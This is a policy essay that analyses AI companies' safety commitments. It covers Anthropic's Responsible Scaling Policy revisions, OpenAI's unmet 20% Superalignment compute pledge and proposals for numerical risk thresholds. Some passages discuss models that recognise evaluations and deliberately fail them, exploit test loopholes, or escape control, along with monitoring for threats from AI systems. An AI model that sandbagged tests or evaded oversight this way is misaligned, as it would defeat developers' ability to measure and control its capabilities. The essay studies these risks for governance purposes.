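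OpenAI also had a simpler way to resume work on Critical models. The 2025 framework requires the company to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards, so OpenAI could end a halt by writing that specification itself. In the same document, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level.

Anthropic's first policy contained only a narrow exception, for an "extreme emergency" such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Version 2.0 extended the exception to cases where any other developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic might then lower its own protections while pressing the US government to regulate.

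GovAI explains that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and lower them if rivals did not keep up, but in version 3.0 it starts from weaker ones and raises them in certain circumstances. For models that could dramatically speed up research, Anthropic promises to delay as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor close to one has strong safety measures. In the second case, it must also match those measures. Neither promise would apply if a single developer near the frontier were careless, and Anthropic thinks that situation likely enough to plan for. If it then relied heavily on a comparison with rivals to justify going ahead, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust would both have to approve.

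The reasoning behind these clauses fits misuse better than loss of control. A terrorist needs only one helpful model, so a second may add little danger. But if two developers each run a system with an independent 5% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is 9.75%. The second developer nearly doubles the danger, and the first one's carelessness does not excuse that. Yet neither company limits its clause to misuse.

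### OpenAI's 20% promise

OpenAI's best-known numerical promise was about research on controlling AI, not containment itself, but it shows what can happen to a figure that nobody outside the company can check. In July 2023 the company set up its Superalignment team to work out how to control superintelligence. According to *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over four years.

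Less than a year later, the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had both resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who all said that it never received anything close to 20%. When the team asked for extra chips between quarterly budgets, senior managers routinely refused. The sources were anonymous and disagreed about when the trouble began. But Leike had said publicly that the team was sometimes "struggling for compute", and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported in April 2026 that the team had received only 1–2%, on the oldest hardware.

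One of Kahn's sources said that the company never clearly explained how to calculate the 20%. The team did not know whether to expect an even 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first and most of it at the end. The promise also covered only a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023, though it is easy to misread it as a fifth of everything the company would ever own. If OpenAI had 100 units at that time, it owed the project 20, or 5 a year over four years. If its total then doubled every year, it would have 800 units at the start of the fourth year, and that year's 5 would be less than 1% of them.

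In July 2024, US senators asked OpenAI what steps it was taking to honour the promise, or else what percentage it was actually dedicating to safety (Office of Senator Schatz, *Letter to OpenAI*). Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, answered that it would continue to uphold its promise of 20% for safety-related research over multiple years (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers*, 2024). In its letter, the company added that it had always meant the promise to cover safety work across OpenAI, not just one team. Altman repeated this in a post, writing of "safety efforts across the entire company" (NDTV, *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers*).

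OpenAI has a point about the team, because the original announcement said it expected "many teams to contribute". But the promise was for aligning superintelligence, and OpenAI had described the new team's work as additional to its existing work on the safety of products like ChatGPT. "Safety efforts across the entire company" covers both, which makes the 20% much easier to reach. OpenAI has until July 2027, so nobody can yet show that it has broken the letter of the promise. The researchers, though, could not use the promise to get chips when they needed them.

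The episode also weakens the idea that employees can enforce a company's promises by leaving or talking to reporters. Some of Kahn's sources feared for their jobs or their shares. OpenAI had made departing employees sign agreements that let it take back their vested equity if they criticised the company. Altman said he had not known of this provision and that the company had never used it. In its letter to the senators, OpenAI pledged not to enforce such agreements unless they were mutual. Leike spoke out and the press reported it, but by then the team no longer existed.

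### Anthropic's defence

Anthropic's main defence of version 3.0 is that catastrophic risk depends on what all developers do. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

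Anthropic gave further reasons in the post that accompanied the new version. It had hoped that reaching a threshold would help persuade governments to act, but its test results were too ambiguous, and policymakers had turned to competitiveness and growth. Even a long laboratory trial left the biological risk unclear, partly because more powerful models had come out by the time it ended. One company might also be unable to put some of the higher-level safeguards in place alone. The research organisation RAND says that stopping the most capable state hackers from stealing weights is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

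Anthropic adds that it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. It deserves credit for not doing so. A company that only wanted to look bound would have kept the promise and weakened its conditions, which would have been much harder for outsiders to notice.

Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) quotes Chris Painter of METR, who had reviewed an early draft, as telling TIME that Anthropic "believes it needs to shift into triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with capabilities. In 2023, Anthropic had promised to pause in roughly that situation.

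The collective-action argument justifies making a pause depend on what rivals do. But the policy had contained an exception for that since version 2.0, and Anthropic conceded in 2026 that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". It could have kept the promise and used the exception if that situation arose.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) says that Anthropic's policy never amounted to "binding ourselves to the mast", as Odysseus did to resist the Sirens. Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025 and led the policy's rewrite, though he gives the views as his own. He says that Anthropic could always revise the policy and that a voluntary pause was never a core goal, but he accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the contrary impression. He wanted such policies to make companies work harder on safeguards, to try out practices that laws might later require, and to build agreement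 about the risks, none of which requires an unbreakable promise.

Karnofsky has good evidence for the first of these effects. Anthropic built filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and he believes they would be much easier to get around if the policy had not existed. Many departments had to cooperate, and a public target gave busy people a reason to. He is not sure the result was worth the effort, which makes his account more believable.

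Karnofsky objects to the old promise because it was distorting Anthropic's judgment. The company's leaders saw a reasonable probability that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years. He saw no way to meet the security requirements by then except to pause, potentially for years, or to put security so far ahead of everything else that the effect would be similar. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could therefore have badly damaged the company, and he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable judgments. He expects that invoking the exception would have alarmed nobody and would have shown other developers that they could scrap a promise once it became inconvenient.

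The 2023 documents only partly support Karnofsky. Anthropic said that the policy would evolve, and when it called its commitments "difficult, binding constraints", it may have meant "binding" as economists do, for a limit that actually restricts someone's choices. But in announcing the policy, Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety procedures fell behind. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its response to the British government, Anthropic said that it was adopting the policy "unilaterally" and called the pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Karnofsky also writes that the policy always warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. That describes version 2.0 well, but it is a generous reading of the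 original policy's exception for rogue states.

Williams and Freund of GovAI disliked version 3.0 at first but came to view it more favourably. They still think that dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible warning, and they doubt that people would react the same way if Anthropic reported high risk but carried on. Companies that modelled their policies on Anthropic's may now weaken them without offering anything in return.

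They weigh this against Anthropic's new Risk Reports, which cover some models that the company uses only internally and explain why it decided to proceed, and against the fact that it has not lowered any existing protection. They would have liked more promises that do not depend on rivals, such as minimum staffing for safety goals. They also point out that Anthropic will be "grading its own homework" without wider outside review.

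In their view, Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and pause, keep it and use the exception, or drop it and explain why. They prefer the last, because a company that relied on the exception would be tempted to argue that it was adding little to the risk even when it was adding a lot. But Anthropic could also have kept the promise and let someone else decide when the exception applied.

### Which criticisms survive

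If Karnofsky's account of the filters is even roughly accurate, published promises achieve something. Not every revision loosened Anthropic's policy. In March 2025 the company added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes, and in April 2026 it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. Anthropic published its changes and its reasons, so the charge that it set out to deceive people is weak, but it did let people rely on the pause more than they should have.

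The central criticism is that a company can release itself from its own rule. This criticism still holds, and the defenders of version 3.0 largely accept it. Karnofsky does not believe that any leading AI company will pause or slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. Williams and Freund already thought Anthropic was unlikely to do so. The defenders disagree with the critics mainly about how much was lost when Anthropic admitted this.

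Karnofsky's account of the pressure on Anthropic's risk assessments strengthens the critics' case. The pressure arose because Anthropic ran the tests and would also suffer from a bad result. Anthropic relieved the pressure by removing the consequence of a bad result. It could instead have given the final judgment to outsiders who had nothing to lose by reporting that a model was dangerous. Anthropic said in February that no well-established organisations existed to review its Risk Reports, and an outside judge of its thresholds would have been at least as hard to find. The embedded evaluators that Amodei promised in September come closer to being outside judges, but they only observe and report.

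## The arguments for and against fixed numbers

An outside judge would still need a standard, and the judge and the company could disagree in good faith about what a word like "significant" means. Outsiders can compare a figure with another company's, check it against a measurement, and see by how much the company missed it if it did. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 specialists, says that phrases like "meaningful uplift" identify a real danger but are too loose to enforce consistently.

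Two models from April 2026 show why comparison matters. Testers gave each model ten attempts at a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack twice, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview six times. OpenAI classed its model as High in cyber capability and introduced safeguards. The stronger result triggered nothing in Anthropic's policy, which no longer mentioned cyberattacks. Anterola and colleagues point out that a shared limit of one completed attack would have applied to both models.

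### Tolerable failure rates in other industries

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue for limiting risk directly. Under their template, the likelihood that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. They consider this more principled than a capability threshold. A company worries about a model that helps novices build weapons because such a model makes a disaster more likely. Unless the company states how much risk is too much, nobody can tell whether it has set its capability threshold in the right place.

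Aviation and nuclear power have used numerical risk limits for decades. The US Federal Aviation Administration allows a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent "continued safe flight and landing". If all the world's aircraft of one type together fly 50 million hours a year, that allows about one such failure every 20 years. British nuclear regulation uses two figures for a person's yearly risk of death. Broadly, a risk above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable, one below 1 in a million needs little further attention, and in between the operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Using two figures prevents a tiny change in an uncertain estimate from turning a forbidden reactor into a permitted one.

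Engineers cannot wait for enough meltdowns to measure these rates, so they estimate them by breaking a catastrophic failure down into smaller events, giving each a probability and combining them. Jackson and colleagues trace this method to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. Suppose a cooling pump fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed, and so does its backup. If the two fail independently, both will fail together once in a million times. But if a flood disables both pumps once in every 10,000 times they are needed, they will fail together about a hundred times as often. So the method depends on identifying failures that are not independent.

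At the Paris summit in 2025, the UK AI Security Institute and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) asked people from both industries whether AI could copy their thresholds. According to the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, participants said this would be difficult because AI systems are new and constantly changing, there is little data on past incidents, and a general-purpose system can cause harm in too many ways for anyone to estimate the total easily. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

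That reply is right that the analysts of 1975 had few serious reactor accidents to learn from, but engineers can test a valve thousands of times, and a valve does not gain new abilities after installation. Traditional risk assessment also assumes that people can list most of the ways a system might fail. Jackson and colleagues do not think this holds for language models, which work in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide the error.

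Koessler and colleagues accept much of this. They recommend that companies state how much risk they would tolerate, use that figure to help set capability thresholds, and then base decisions mainly on those thresholds, which are easier to test. They would ultimately have regulators set the tolerable level of risk. That is sensible, because a company that chose its own figure would be deciding how much danger other people should accept for the sake of its product.

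### From attempted attacks to expected harm

Anterola and colleagues try to carry out this plan in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. Their basic quantity is expected harm, which is the number of attacks attempted in a year times the chance that each succeeds times the harm each success causes.

Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year on some kind of target, 1% succeed, and each success costs the victim $10 million. That gives 10 successes and $100 million of expected harm. If an AI model raises the success rate to 1.5%, there are 15 successes and $150 million of harm, so the model adds $50 million a year. Subtracting the original $100 million avoids blaming the developer for crimes that would have happened anyway. If the model also led criminals to make 200 more attempts, the total would be 1,200 × 1.5% × $10 million, or $180 million, and the added harm would be $80 million.

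The last step adjusts for how the developer releases the model. Public access over the internet has a multiplier of 1, and other forms of release are scaled relative to it. If vetting customers cut criminals' access to a tenth, the $50 million would fall to $5 million. If publishing the weights doubled their access, it would rise to $100 million. A limit of $20 million a year would therefore allow the release to vetted customers but forbid publishing the weights. This is an advantage over a threshold based only on the model, since the same model can be tolerable in one setting and dangerous in another.

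For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues start from an estimated global cybercrime cost of about $500 billion a year, which they divide among ten kinds of attack. One is stealing passwords by phishing, which they put at $80 billion, based on 80 million attempts a year, a 10% success rate and a $10,000 loss per success. They assume that a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add 20% more attempts, and that 12% of these would succeed. The added loss would be 16 million × 12% × $10,000, or $19.2 billion a year. Across all ten kinds of attack, they estimate that public access to such a model would cause $67.9 billion of extra harm a year.

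| How the developer releases the model | Multiplier | Added harm per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public access | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Use inside the company only | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

They compare these sums with the $1 billion figure in California and New York law's definitions of catastrophic risk. To stay below that figure, a developer would have to cut criminals' effective access to about 1.5% of what public release would give them. They acknowledge that the comparison is loose, because the statutory figure applies to a single incident and theirs is the total for a year of mostly small crimes.

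### How much the cyber figure can bear

Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that these numbers have little support. The 90% confidence interval for the $500 billion figure runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and that range alone moves the result for public access between $13.6 billion and $135.8 billion. They chose the numbers for the ten kinds of attack to add up to $500 billion. They also chose the release multipliers, which determine which releases pass, without basing them on measurements.

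Mythos Preview completed the simulated network attack in 60% of its attempts, and the calculation uses this figure as its success rate against large organisations. But Anterola and colleagues get 8.4% when they multiply estimated success rates for the separate phases of such an attack. They flag the sevenfold gap as an open question. Using the lower figure would reduce the total from $67.9 billion to about $52 billion.

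They also leave out defenders' use of AI. If defensive AI cancelled half the added harm from high-volume crime such as phishing and email fraud, the total would fall to $43.1 billion. Other choices lower the estimate, such as counting only the additional phishing attempts. If AI also raised the success rate of the existing 80 million attempts from 10% to 12%, the added harm from phishing would be $35.2 billion instead of $19.2 billion.

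None of these changes brings the estimated harm from public access anywhere near $1 billion. Anterola and colleagues therefore draw one firm conclusion, that a public release exceeds the reference figure whichever estimate of global damage they use. Most of the estimated harm comes from their assumption that AI adds 10–20% more phishing, fraud and similar crime, whether or not the model can break into a company network by itself. The total is $67.9 billion if the model completes six attacks in ten, $55.9 billion if it completes two, and still $49.9 billion if it completes none. A limit of $1 billion would therefore rule out public access to a model that failed the network test every time. Society already tolerates far more harm than that limit allows if the assumption is right, and if it is wrong, the calculation does little to show which models are dangerous.

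### A limit without dollars

The cyber limit that Anterola and colleagues propose does not depend on the dollar figures. At its lowest level, a company would need stronger safeguards once a model can complete the 32-step attack at all, using at most 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). The token budget matters because models succeed more often when they can work for longer, and testers have not found a point where more tokens stop helping. A company that tested the same model on a smaller budget could truthfully report that it never completed the attack.

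A single lucky run can still decide the result under this rule, although the rule is meant to prevent that. It requires the lower end of a Clopper–Pearson confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, which happens whenever the model succeeds even once. One success in ten attempts puts the lower end at about 0.25%. The number of attempts therefore determines how strict the rule is. A model that completes the attack 5% of the time has a 40% chance of doing so at least once in ten attempts, and a 92% chance in fifty.

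This is a flaw in the rule's design, and it is easy to repair. Testers could fix the number of attempts, as Anterola and colleagues already propose, and require two or three completions. More importantly, an outsider with the logs could find the flaw, argue about it and check the result after the repair, without anyone first having to agree on the worldwide cost of cybercrime.

### Biological weapons and automated research

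The same method produces no limit for biological weapons. Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into six stages, from choosing an agent to evading detection, and multiply the chances of success at each. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of planning the attack correctly, a 10% chance of obtaining the materials and a 2% chance of managing everything else. The overall chance is 0.1%. A model that gives perfect planning advice raises it to 0.2%, the most that planning advice alone can achieve. But if automated laboratories then raised the chance of managing everything else from 2% to 20%, the overall chance would reach 2%. A good limit would have to give most weight to the practical stages, where AI has more room to help.

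Existing tests mostly measure the early steps of a biological attack. Models score close to the maximum on questions about planning, and no test that covers the whole chain of steps meets the standard of independent validation that Anterola and colleagues require. Sophisticated biological attacks are also so rare that there is no success rate to observe. Experts can improve their guesses about attacks that have never happened, but they cannot check them against data, as they eventually can with estimates for cybercrime.

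Anthropic's own trials show how unreliable a fixed threshold would be. The company measured how much better people did on a weapons-related protocol with its model's help. The ratio was 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 for Claude Opus 4.5, just short of a pre-registered threshold of 2. Anthropic then judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful. The trials were small and the published ratios had no confidence intervals, so a rule that halted releases at 2 would have depended on a difference that may be noise.

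For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues limit the speed of progress instead of estimating harm, because nobody has seen AI take over its own development before. A model would cross the threshold if AI progress ran at five times its earlier trend for at least three months. They chose this threshold to fit the wording of three companies. Anthropic refers to a doubled rate over a year, which amounts to two years of progress in one. OpenAI refers to a fivefold rate for "several months", which amounts to 15 months of progress in three if "several" means three. In both cases, the company ends up a year ahead of trend.

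The measure of progress used here is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145 in November 2025, and Mythos Preview scored 161 in April 2026, 134 days later. Progress between them was about 43.6 points a year, 2.66 times the rate of about 16.4 points a year between two earlier Anthropic models. Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175 to cross the threshold.

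Of the three results, this comes closest to a number that an outsider could apply now. It is also the most lenient reading of the companies' policies. Progress at 2.66 times the trend is more than double, so it would satisfy Anthropic's wording if it lasted a year and automation plausibly explained it, yet it is far below the proposed limit. The baseline comes from just two models. Anthropic calculated the scores itself, using a different selection of benchmarks from Epoch's, so an outsider could not look them up. The measure also shows only how fast the company improved before it had the new model to help with the next one.

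### The measurement objections

Both sides agree that choosing thresholds is hard. Schuett, Choi and colleagues surveyed 166 experts for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) because it was unclear which thresholds would be appropriate and how to set them. In *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, attributes the difficulty to the technology's rapid development and complexity, and to the immature understanding of its risks.

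Anthropic draws the strongest conclusion from this and prefers safety arguments to detailed tests set in advance. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), the company says it found fixed lists of controls for future models "overly rigid". It would like third parties to decide whether a developer's argument is good enough, but admits that developers may have very different ideas of what a good argument is.

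The complaint about rigidity is persuasive when applied to lists of controls, since a list from 2023 may require something useless in 2026 and omit something essential. A company can avoid this problem by committing to a result and leaving the method open. The aviation figure works this way, since it doesn't specify how to build a wing. A developer could promise that outside testers will fail to get past its filters in 1,000 hours of trying, and then change the filters as often as it likes.

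Anthropic's complaint that its thresholds proved ambiguous is weaker, because much of the ambiguity came from their wording. Anterola and colleagues quote Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.7, in which the company found it "hard to be confident" whether a model passed its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons. That threshold depends on the word "significantly". For the higher threshold, Anthropic wrote that on a literal reading many existing models already gave significant help. Setting a number would not have clarified the underlying science, but Anthropic would have had to decide in advance how much help counted as significant.

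A harder problem for any test is that the model may recognise it. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so developers could miss dangerous abilities. For example, a model might be able to complete an attack 60% of the time but deliberately fail nine times out of ten when it recognises a test. If it recognises every test, testers will measure a success rate of 6%, and more than half the time they will see no success in ten attempts. A low score may therefore not mean that the model can't do the task, though a high score still shows that it can. So developers can safely use a numerical limit to trigger safeguards, but staying under the limit should never be enough to justify removing them.

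The lack of disasters also makes fixed numbers hard to check. Insurers can test a flood model against records of floods. Jackson and colleagues note that nobody can do the same for AI catastrophes, and that the purpose of modelling them is to prevent the events that would supply the data. Years without a catastrophe are only weak evidence that the risk is low. Even if the chance of one were 63% a year, there would still be a 5% chance of three years without one. After ten years without one, the same reasoning would rule out only an annual chance above about 26%. Such a record could not come close to supporting a figure as low as aviation's one in a billion.

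Breaking the catastrophe into steps helps less than it did for reactors, because an AI model that is good at one step is probably good at the others. If two safeguards each have a 10% chance of failing and fail independently, both fail 1% of the time. If the same trick defeats both, both fail 10% of the time. Most current models of AI risk assume independence, according to Jackson and colleagues, although the assumption is rarely justified. Estimating how the parameters depend on each other is laborious, because five parameters form 10 pairs and ten form 45.

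A precise estimate can give false comfort. Participants in the workshop worried that detailed models built on poor data would look more accurate than they were. Many models also cover only the scenarios their makers thought of, so their results are closer to minimum estimates. Such estimates are good enough for deciding which of two safeguards to build first, but using them to check compliance with a limit is dangerous. A company could report a risk of three expected deaths a year against a limit of ten when it had left out the scenario most likely to kill people. The OECD's participants added that a probability can hide a value judgement. A limit of ten deaths looks like a technical finding, but someone had to decide that ten was acceptable.

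Companies may also game a number. They can train a model on material similar to the test, run the test with too small a budget, or stop just below the threshold. Anterola and colleagues concede that a company could stay under their limit on the speed of progress by delaying a model's release, since they calculate the speed from release dates. The more a threshold burdens the company, the stronger the temptation. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky described that pressure at Anthropic, where the thresholds were mostly verbal. Companies can game verbal thresholds too, by interpreting them generously, and outsiders will have more trouble proving it.

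Jackson and colleagues still support using numbers despite these objections. They want several risk models for each danger, built on different assumptions, so that researchers can compare them as climate scientists do. Two models might give different estimates of the annual damage but both show that one safeguard prevents more of it than another. Researchers could also check parts of a model, for example by running trials in which novices attempt a hacking task with and without AI. Even a poor estimate can be useful if readers can see how it was made. Because Anterola and colleagues published their inputs, a reader can see that assumptions about phishing largely determine the total, and replace them. This would be much harder to do with a written argument that the risk is low.

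### Observations and estimates

The two sides often mean different kinds of numbers. The objections about missing data, untested assumptions and false comfort apply mainly to estimates of harm, and much less to counts of events in a test. Some rules without numbers are easier to check than either estimates or counts.

| Possible rule | Does it contain a figure? | What would an outsider check? |
| --- | --- | --- |
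| The model may add no more than 10 expected deaths a year | Yes | An estimate built on judgements about attacks that have not happened |
| The model stays on isolated machines if it completes a standard attack 2 or more times in 10 | Yes | Test logs, the token budget and the version of the model |
| The weights stay on machines with no internet connection until an outside examiner signs a release | No | The machines and the signature |
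| The model must not significantly help novices | No | The company's opinion of what is significant |

The first rule describes most precisely what people care about, but two honest auditors could reach answers that differ by a factor of a hundred. The third rule has no threshold, but an auditor could establish in an afternoon whether the company had broken it. So a qualitative rule with observable conditions can constrain a company more than a number based on guesses, and it might be the better commitment even though it isn't quantitative.

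The second rule is the most useful model for a limit on capability because it combines a figure with something observable. Its weakness is that someone must argue that two completed attacks on a test network indicate enough real-world danger to justify isolation, which brings back some of the uncertainty about harm. But people have that argument once, in public, when they set the limit, rather than each time a company has a finished model and a launch date.

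How certain a limit needs to be also depends on what happens when a model crosses it. A rough number is good enough for ordering another month of testing, because a false alarm wastes only that month, but it is a poor basis for deleting a model. Companies could therefore adopt low, rough limits that trigger inspection now and attach more severe consequences to higher ones, as British nuclear regulators do in using two figures.

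Most of the argument concerns the condition that triggers a promise, but the promised action can also contain numbers, many of which require no forecast of harm. A company could limit how many employees can copy a model's weights, or how much data can leave the servers that hold them. If the weights fill one terabyte and only 10 gigabytes a day can leave, a thief using that connection needs at least 100 days to take them all. Anthropic's doubts about setting detailed thresholds for future models are not a reason to avoid such a limit for the models it already has.

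## The numbers in Anthropic's policy and its November 2026 actions

Most of the figures in Anthropic's current policy set deadlines for documents, and only two can trigger stronger safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8, and Anthropic still lists it as the newest version on its policy page, which was updated on December 2. Version 3.4 was therefore in force in November, when the company decided that it had reached one of its own thresholds.

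| Figure | What it governs | Kind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 to 6 months | Time between Risk Reports | Procedural |
| 30 days | How out of date a Risk Report may be when it appears | Procedural |
| 30 days | Time to publish an analysis after finding that a model in internal use is significantly riskier than earlier ones | Procedural |
| 1 week, then 30 days | Time to send a report to outside reviewers, then time for them to comment | Procedural |
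| 200 employees | Minimum number who receive the unredacted report | Procedural |
| Every quarter; about once a year | Updates to the board on suspected breaches; outside check that Anthropic followed its procedures | Procedural |
| Millions of dollars; hundreds of specialists | The attackers' budget, and how rare the expertise is, in the threshold for novel weapons | Definition |
| 3 model generations | Minimum period for measuring the earlier pace of progress | Definition |
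| Factor of 5 | Relative cost at which models could replace all research staff | Trigger |
| Double | Pace of AI progress compared with the earlier pace | Trigger |

Some of these requirements are less strict than they appear. The 30-day deadline for a riskier internal model starts when Anthropic determines that the model is riskier, not when staff begin to use it. If the company took two months to decide, it could publish three months after first use and still be on time. Anthropic must publish policy changes by the day they take effect, so it need not give advance notice. The yearly outside check covers the main procedures but not whether the results were safe.

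The policy's other thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons and models that might sabotage their developer's work. The policy sets no number for determining whether a model has reached them.

### Doubling the pace of progress

Either of the two triggers is enough to meet the threshold for automated research. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost "within a factor of 5" of theirs. The factor makes the threshold easier to reach, because a model can count even if it costs more than the staff it could replace. If the staff cost $1 billion a year, for example, a model that could do all their work for $5 billion would count.

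The other trigger is the pace of progress. For it to apply, Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as the best sustained pace it has seen without such help. It must also be plausible that the automation of research, rather than more staff or computing power, explains a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

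AI progress compounds, so doubling its pace more than doubles the yearly gain. In Anthropic's example, developers use three times as much computing power each year and their algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain (3 × 3). Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one, which raises the yearly gain to 81-fold (9 × 9). The monthly gain rises from about 20% to about 44%.

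If computing power still only triples, better algorithms have to supply the remaining 27-fold gain, which is three ordinary years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one year.

Researchers would have to speed up by even more. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace of discovery grows with the square root of the labour, so tripling the pace takes nine times as much labour. Cotra estimates that AI would have to multiply researchers' labour by roughly four to nine, and perhaps by ten once the easier discoveries have run out. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelvefold. Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain, but on almost any assumptions, doubling the pace of progress requires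 far more than doubling productivity.

Anthropic has had trouble settling this definition. Version 3.0 referred to compressing two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one, which readers could take to mean doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic ruled out that reading in April. In July it also ruled out counting cases where AI doubles the pace only relative to what would have happened without it. If progress would have slowed to half its earlier pace without AI tools, and the tools keep it level, the threshold is not met because progress is not speeding up. Anthropic wants the threshold to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, but concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

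### What crossing the threshold requires

Anthropic need not pause when it reaches this threshold. Its plan as a company is to do five things:

- complete ambitious research projects on protecting its systems from the best-resourced attackers;
- reach an "eyes on everything" state, in which it logs all critical AI-development activity and uses AI to search the logs for threats from staff or from AI systems;
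- assess its models' alignment systematically, partly by examining their internal workings;
- become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all the participants in its public bounty programmes combined;
- report on all of this, with review by at least one outside expert.

The policy sets no deadline for the first four. Anthropic introduces the list with "We will" but explains that it only summarises promises made elsewhere in the policy and in related documents. One of those documents is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals are "not hard commitments". Part of Anthropic's response to its most precise threshold therefore depends on goals that it may revise.

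The roadmap has still produced results. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a goal, set in February, of matching or beating the company's bounty hunters by January 1, 2027, at least on the filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic built an automated system, compared it with bounties run on its biological weapons filters between April 20 and September 11, and declared the goal complete on October 6. It had also launched its ambitious security projects by April. Anthropic graded this work itself, but the goal had a date and a comparison that an outsider could repeat, which is more than the policy offers on the same subject.

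Anthropic uses the word "commit" for its governance duties. It must have a Responsible Scaling Officer, brief the Long-Term Benefit Trust regularly, and protect employees from retaliation for reporting breaches. It must not use non-disparagement agreements to stop people raising safety concerns. An employee could easily recognise a breach of these duties, and the last one addresses a problem that OpenAI has had. But the duties only cover who makes decisions and who is told about them, so a company could fulfil them all and still go ahead with a dangerous model.

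The industry-wide recommendations are much stricter. At the research threshold, a developer should make a strong argument that its models will not make even a team backed by a leading state significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether the team uses the models or steals their weights. The argument should also cover the developer's own insiders, including the chief executive, and show that the models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves. Anthropic expects this to require security at roughly the fourth of RAND's five levels. The recommendations address containment more fully than Anthropic's own plan, but the company does not promise to follow them unilaterally.

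### The promise to delay

In an appendix to the policy, Anthropic promises to delay a "highly capable" model if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay lasts until the company has "a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained" or no longer believes it has "a significant lead".

The promise to delay applies only while Anthropic has a significant lead, and delaying shrinks that lead. Suppose Anthropic is five months ahead of its nearest rival and regards a lead of more than two months as significant. If the rival kept going, Anthropic could delay for about three months and would then be free to proceed, even if it still had no strong argument. The policy doesn't specify how long a significant lead is, so Anthropic would also decide when the delay could end.

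Anthropic's promise covers a situation in which there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. Its chief executive, Amodei, has more or less ruled out that situation. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, he wrote on November 30 that American frontier companies "are rarely more than a few months apart".

The parallel promise applies when every such competitor has strong safety measures. That condition looks no more likely to be met, since Amodei had cited the attack by OpenAI's agents as a reason for slowing down. Under the appendix's remaining promise, Anthropic will make a "significant effort" to match a rival's better safeguard if it could do so at similar cost, but will not necessarily delay.

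Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that "we would stop" if the company no longer believed it could build AI safely. That condition depends on the company's own belief, which outsiders cannot measure.

### Containment in the August 2026 Risk Report

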